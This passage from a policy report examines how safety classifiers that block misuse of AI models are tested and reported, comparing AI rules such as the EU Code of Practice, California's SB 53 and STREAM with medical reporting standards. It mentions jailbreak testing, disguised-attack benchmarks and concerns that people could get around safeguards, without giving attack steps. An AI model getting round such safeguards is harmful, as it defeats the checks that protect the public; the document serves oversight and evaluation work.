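All these numbers assume the prompts are independent. Suppose a tester writes ten prompts on each of 600 topics, and the results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2. The 6,000 prompts then give as much information as about 2,100 independent ones. If the classifier blocks none of them, the test supports an FPR below 0.14% rather than 0.05%.

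#### What these tests can't measure

Probing a classifier with harmless prompts can estimate its false positive rate, but not its precision or how much harm it misses. The estimate applies only to prompts like those in the test, since outsiders don't know what mix of questions other users send.

Outside testers also can't see some flags. A classifier may alert a reviewer or send a request for a second check without blocking the answer. When no answer appears, testers may not know whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the answer.

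Outsiders usually see only the result at the developer's chosen threshold. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some commercial services don't provide the probability scores that certain performance measures require. Without these scores, a tester can't tell whether a slightly different threshold would block far fewer harmless requests.

Outsiders can send attacks as well. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a benchmark that varies how harmful a prompt is and how heavily it is disguised, and that requires a low false-positive rate for a detector to count as reliable. The specialised commercial detectors tested on it performed poorly. Such a test measures recall on the tester's own attacks, and the tester risks losing their account for sending them.

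The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, offers some outsiders better access. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one already assessed are exempt.

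Evaluators could run the same attacks on both versions to find out which would have worked without the safeguards. They need to know this to turn an attack success rate into a miss rate. The Code also bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days.

### Medicine's rules for reporting tests

According to Antonijevic and colleagues, the medical reporting standard STARD 2015 recommends publishing the full cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard, along with a flow diagram that shows where the denominators came from. A similar diagram for a safety classifier could show how many prompts received no verdict and how many the researchers removed because of disputed labels.

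STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the STARD guidelines to diagnostic tests that use AI. It emphasises clear reporting of how researchers built their datasets, how they evaluated the model and whether the results apply in the clinic. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific reporting guidelines.

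The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, issued guidance on reporting their results in 2007. Antonijevic and colleagues cite it when they explain that readers may be unable to rebuild the counts, check the figures for consistency or calculate predictive values if a study omits part of the table. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers who need the FDA's permission to sell a test have a strong reason to follow it.

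Researchers don't follow the guidelines consistently. Antonijevic and colleagues cite audits from 2005 and 2008 which found that reporting was often too incomplete for readers to rebuild the table. Those audits predate the 2015 version of the guidelines, but a 2025 audit of medical imaging studies still found uneven compliance.

The guidelines are probably still worth having. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, cite evidence that reporting guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them. A standard also lets a reviewer ask for the missing row without arguing that it matters.

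### What the AI rules require

None of the main AI rules and standards specifically requires all four counts for a safety classifier. Most don't mention false-positive rates at all.

#### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the Code give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. Each report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also describe the model's safeguards and their limitations. The company must also test how well the safeguards work, including against jailbreaks.

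These rules could easily cover recall, but it is harder to argue that they cover an FPR, because blocking a harmless question about toxins doesn't create a systemic risk. One of the Code's opening principles recognises the value of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, but the reporting rules don't require any figure based on that principle.

Each report must contain at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. With enough examples, its own staff could label them and estimate error rates, though only for the test sets.

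According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

#### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI models emphasizes public disclosure more than the EU's AI Act, which has companies report directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

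Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that they can put this information in a system card. A company could therefore meet the requirement with the kind of partial figures that system cards contain now.

The law also requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it approaches adopting national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The industry has not yet agreed on a standard for reporting error rates, but if it did, these developers would have to explain publicly how they dealt with it.

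#### UK guidance and the STREAM standard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating what a safeguard must achieve, listing the safeguards they plan to use, gathering evidence that these work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. The institute recommends involving outside experts and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary. It doesn't name any error rates in its summary.

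*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed checklist, with 28 criteria. It is designed for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, not for tests of their safeguards, but several of its criteria would also suit a classifier report. These cover the number of test items, the uncertainty in the results, the safeguards active during the test, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders.

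In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. All three reports predate STREAM, and the researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed.

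An incomplete description of a test can also mislead readers. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an easier, single-answer version of a virology test, and both scored 59%. When the test's creators later used the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Testing a safety classifier only on obvious attacks could similarly hide a difference between versions.

#### A proposal that includes false positives

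*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to calling for the full table. It recommends that developers report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts.

If a shared benchmark has a known number of harmful and benign prompts, readers can calculate all four counts from those two rates. The report also recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, since safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access. This would have helped with Fable 5, whose fallback was automatic in Anthropic's apps but not through the API.

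The proposal would still leave precision on real traffic and the number of real misses unknown. It is also only a recommendation, so developers can ignore it.

| Rule or standard | Error rates | All four counts | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Sensitivity and specificity | Yes | Public |
| EU Code of Practice | Not specified | No | AI Office, with public summaries if necessary |
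| California's SB 53 | Not specified | No | Public |
| AI Security Institute's summary | Not specified | No | Developers and outside reviewers |
| STREAM | None for safeguards | No | Public |
| GovAI proposal | Safeguard performance and FPR on shared benchmarks | Not directly, but usually recoverable | Not specified in its summary |

### Public counts or confidential review

Published figures let people check a company's claims without relying on the company or a regulator. They also let customers compare products. A biologist choosing a model needs to know how often it will block ordinary work, and can't learn that from a confidential report to a government.

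McCaslin and colleagues point to industries where companies hid or distorted safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. These cases are a good reason not to let a company decide alone which results the public sees, though they don't show that AI companies are doing the same.

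There are also good reasons for confidentiality. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. According to techUK (2024), the institute planned to publish only selected results and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. If a developer knew the exact prompts, it could train its classifier to catch those and little else.

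Companies can cite the danger of spreading harmful information to hide more than they need to. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many biological-risk evaluations were very opaque, and concluded that this danger was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Confidential review also needs a proper process and enough staff to check the figures in unredacted reports. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how US officials who feared that people could get around Fable's safeguards improvised and passed on their concerns informally. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

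California uses both approaches. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed risk assessments of models used internally from the public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office.

For safety classifiers, companies can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the numbers of true and false positives without the prompts and conversations behind them. The prompts could help someone evade a classifier, and the conversations contain private information. Companies could handle this material as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive test details, by giving it to an independent third party and including that party's statement in their public reports.

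An outside reviewer could audit unflagged traffic by reading a sample of exchanges in confidence. The company would then publish the sample size, the number of harmful exchanges found and the resulting upper limit on misses. If the reviewer found a serious weakness, the company could withhold those figures until it had fixed the problem, but still publish the flag rate and precision immediately.
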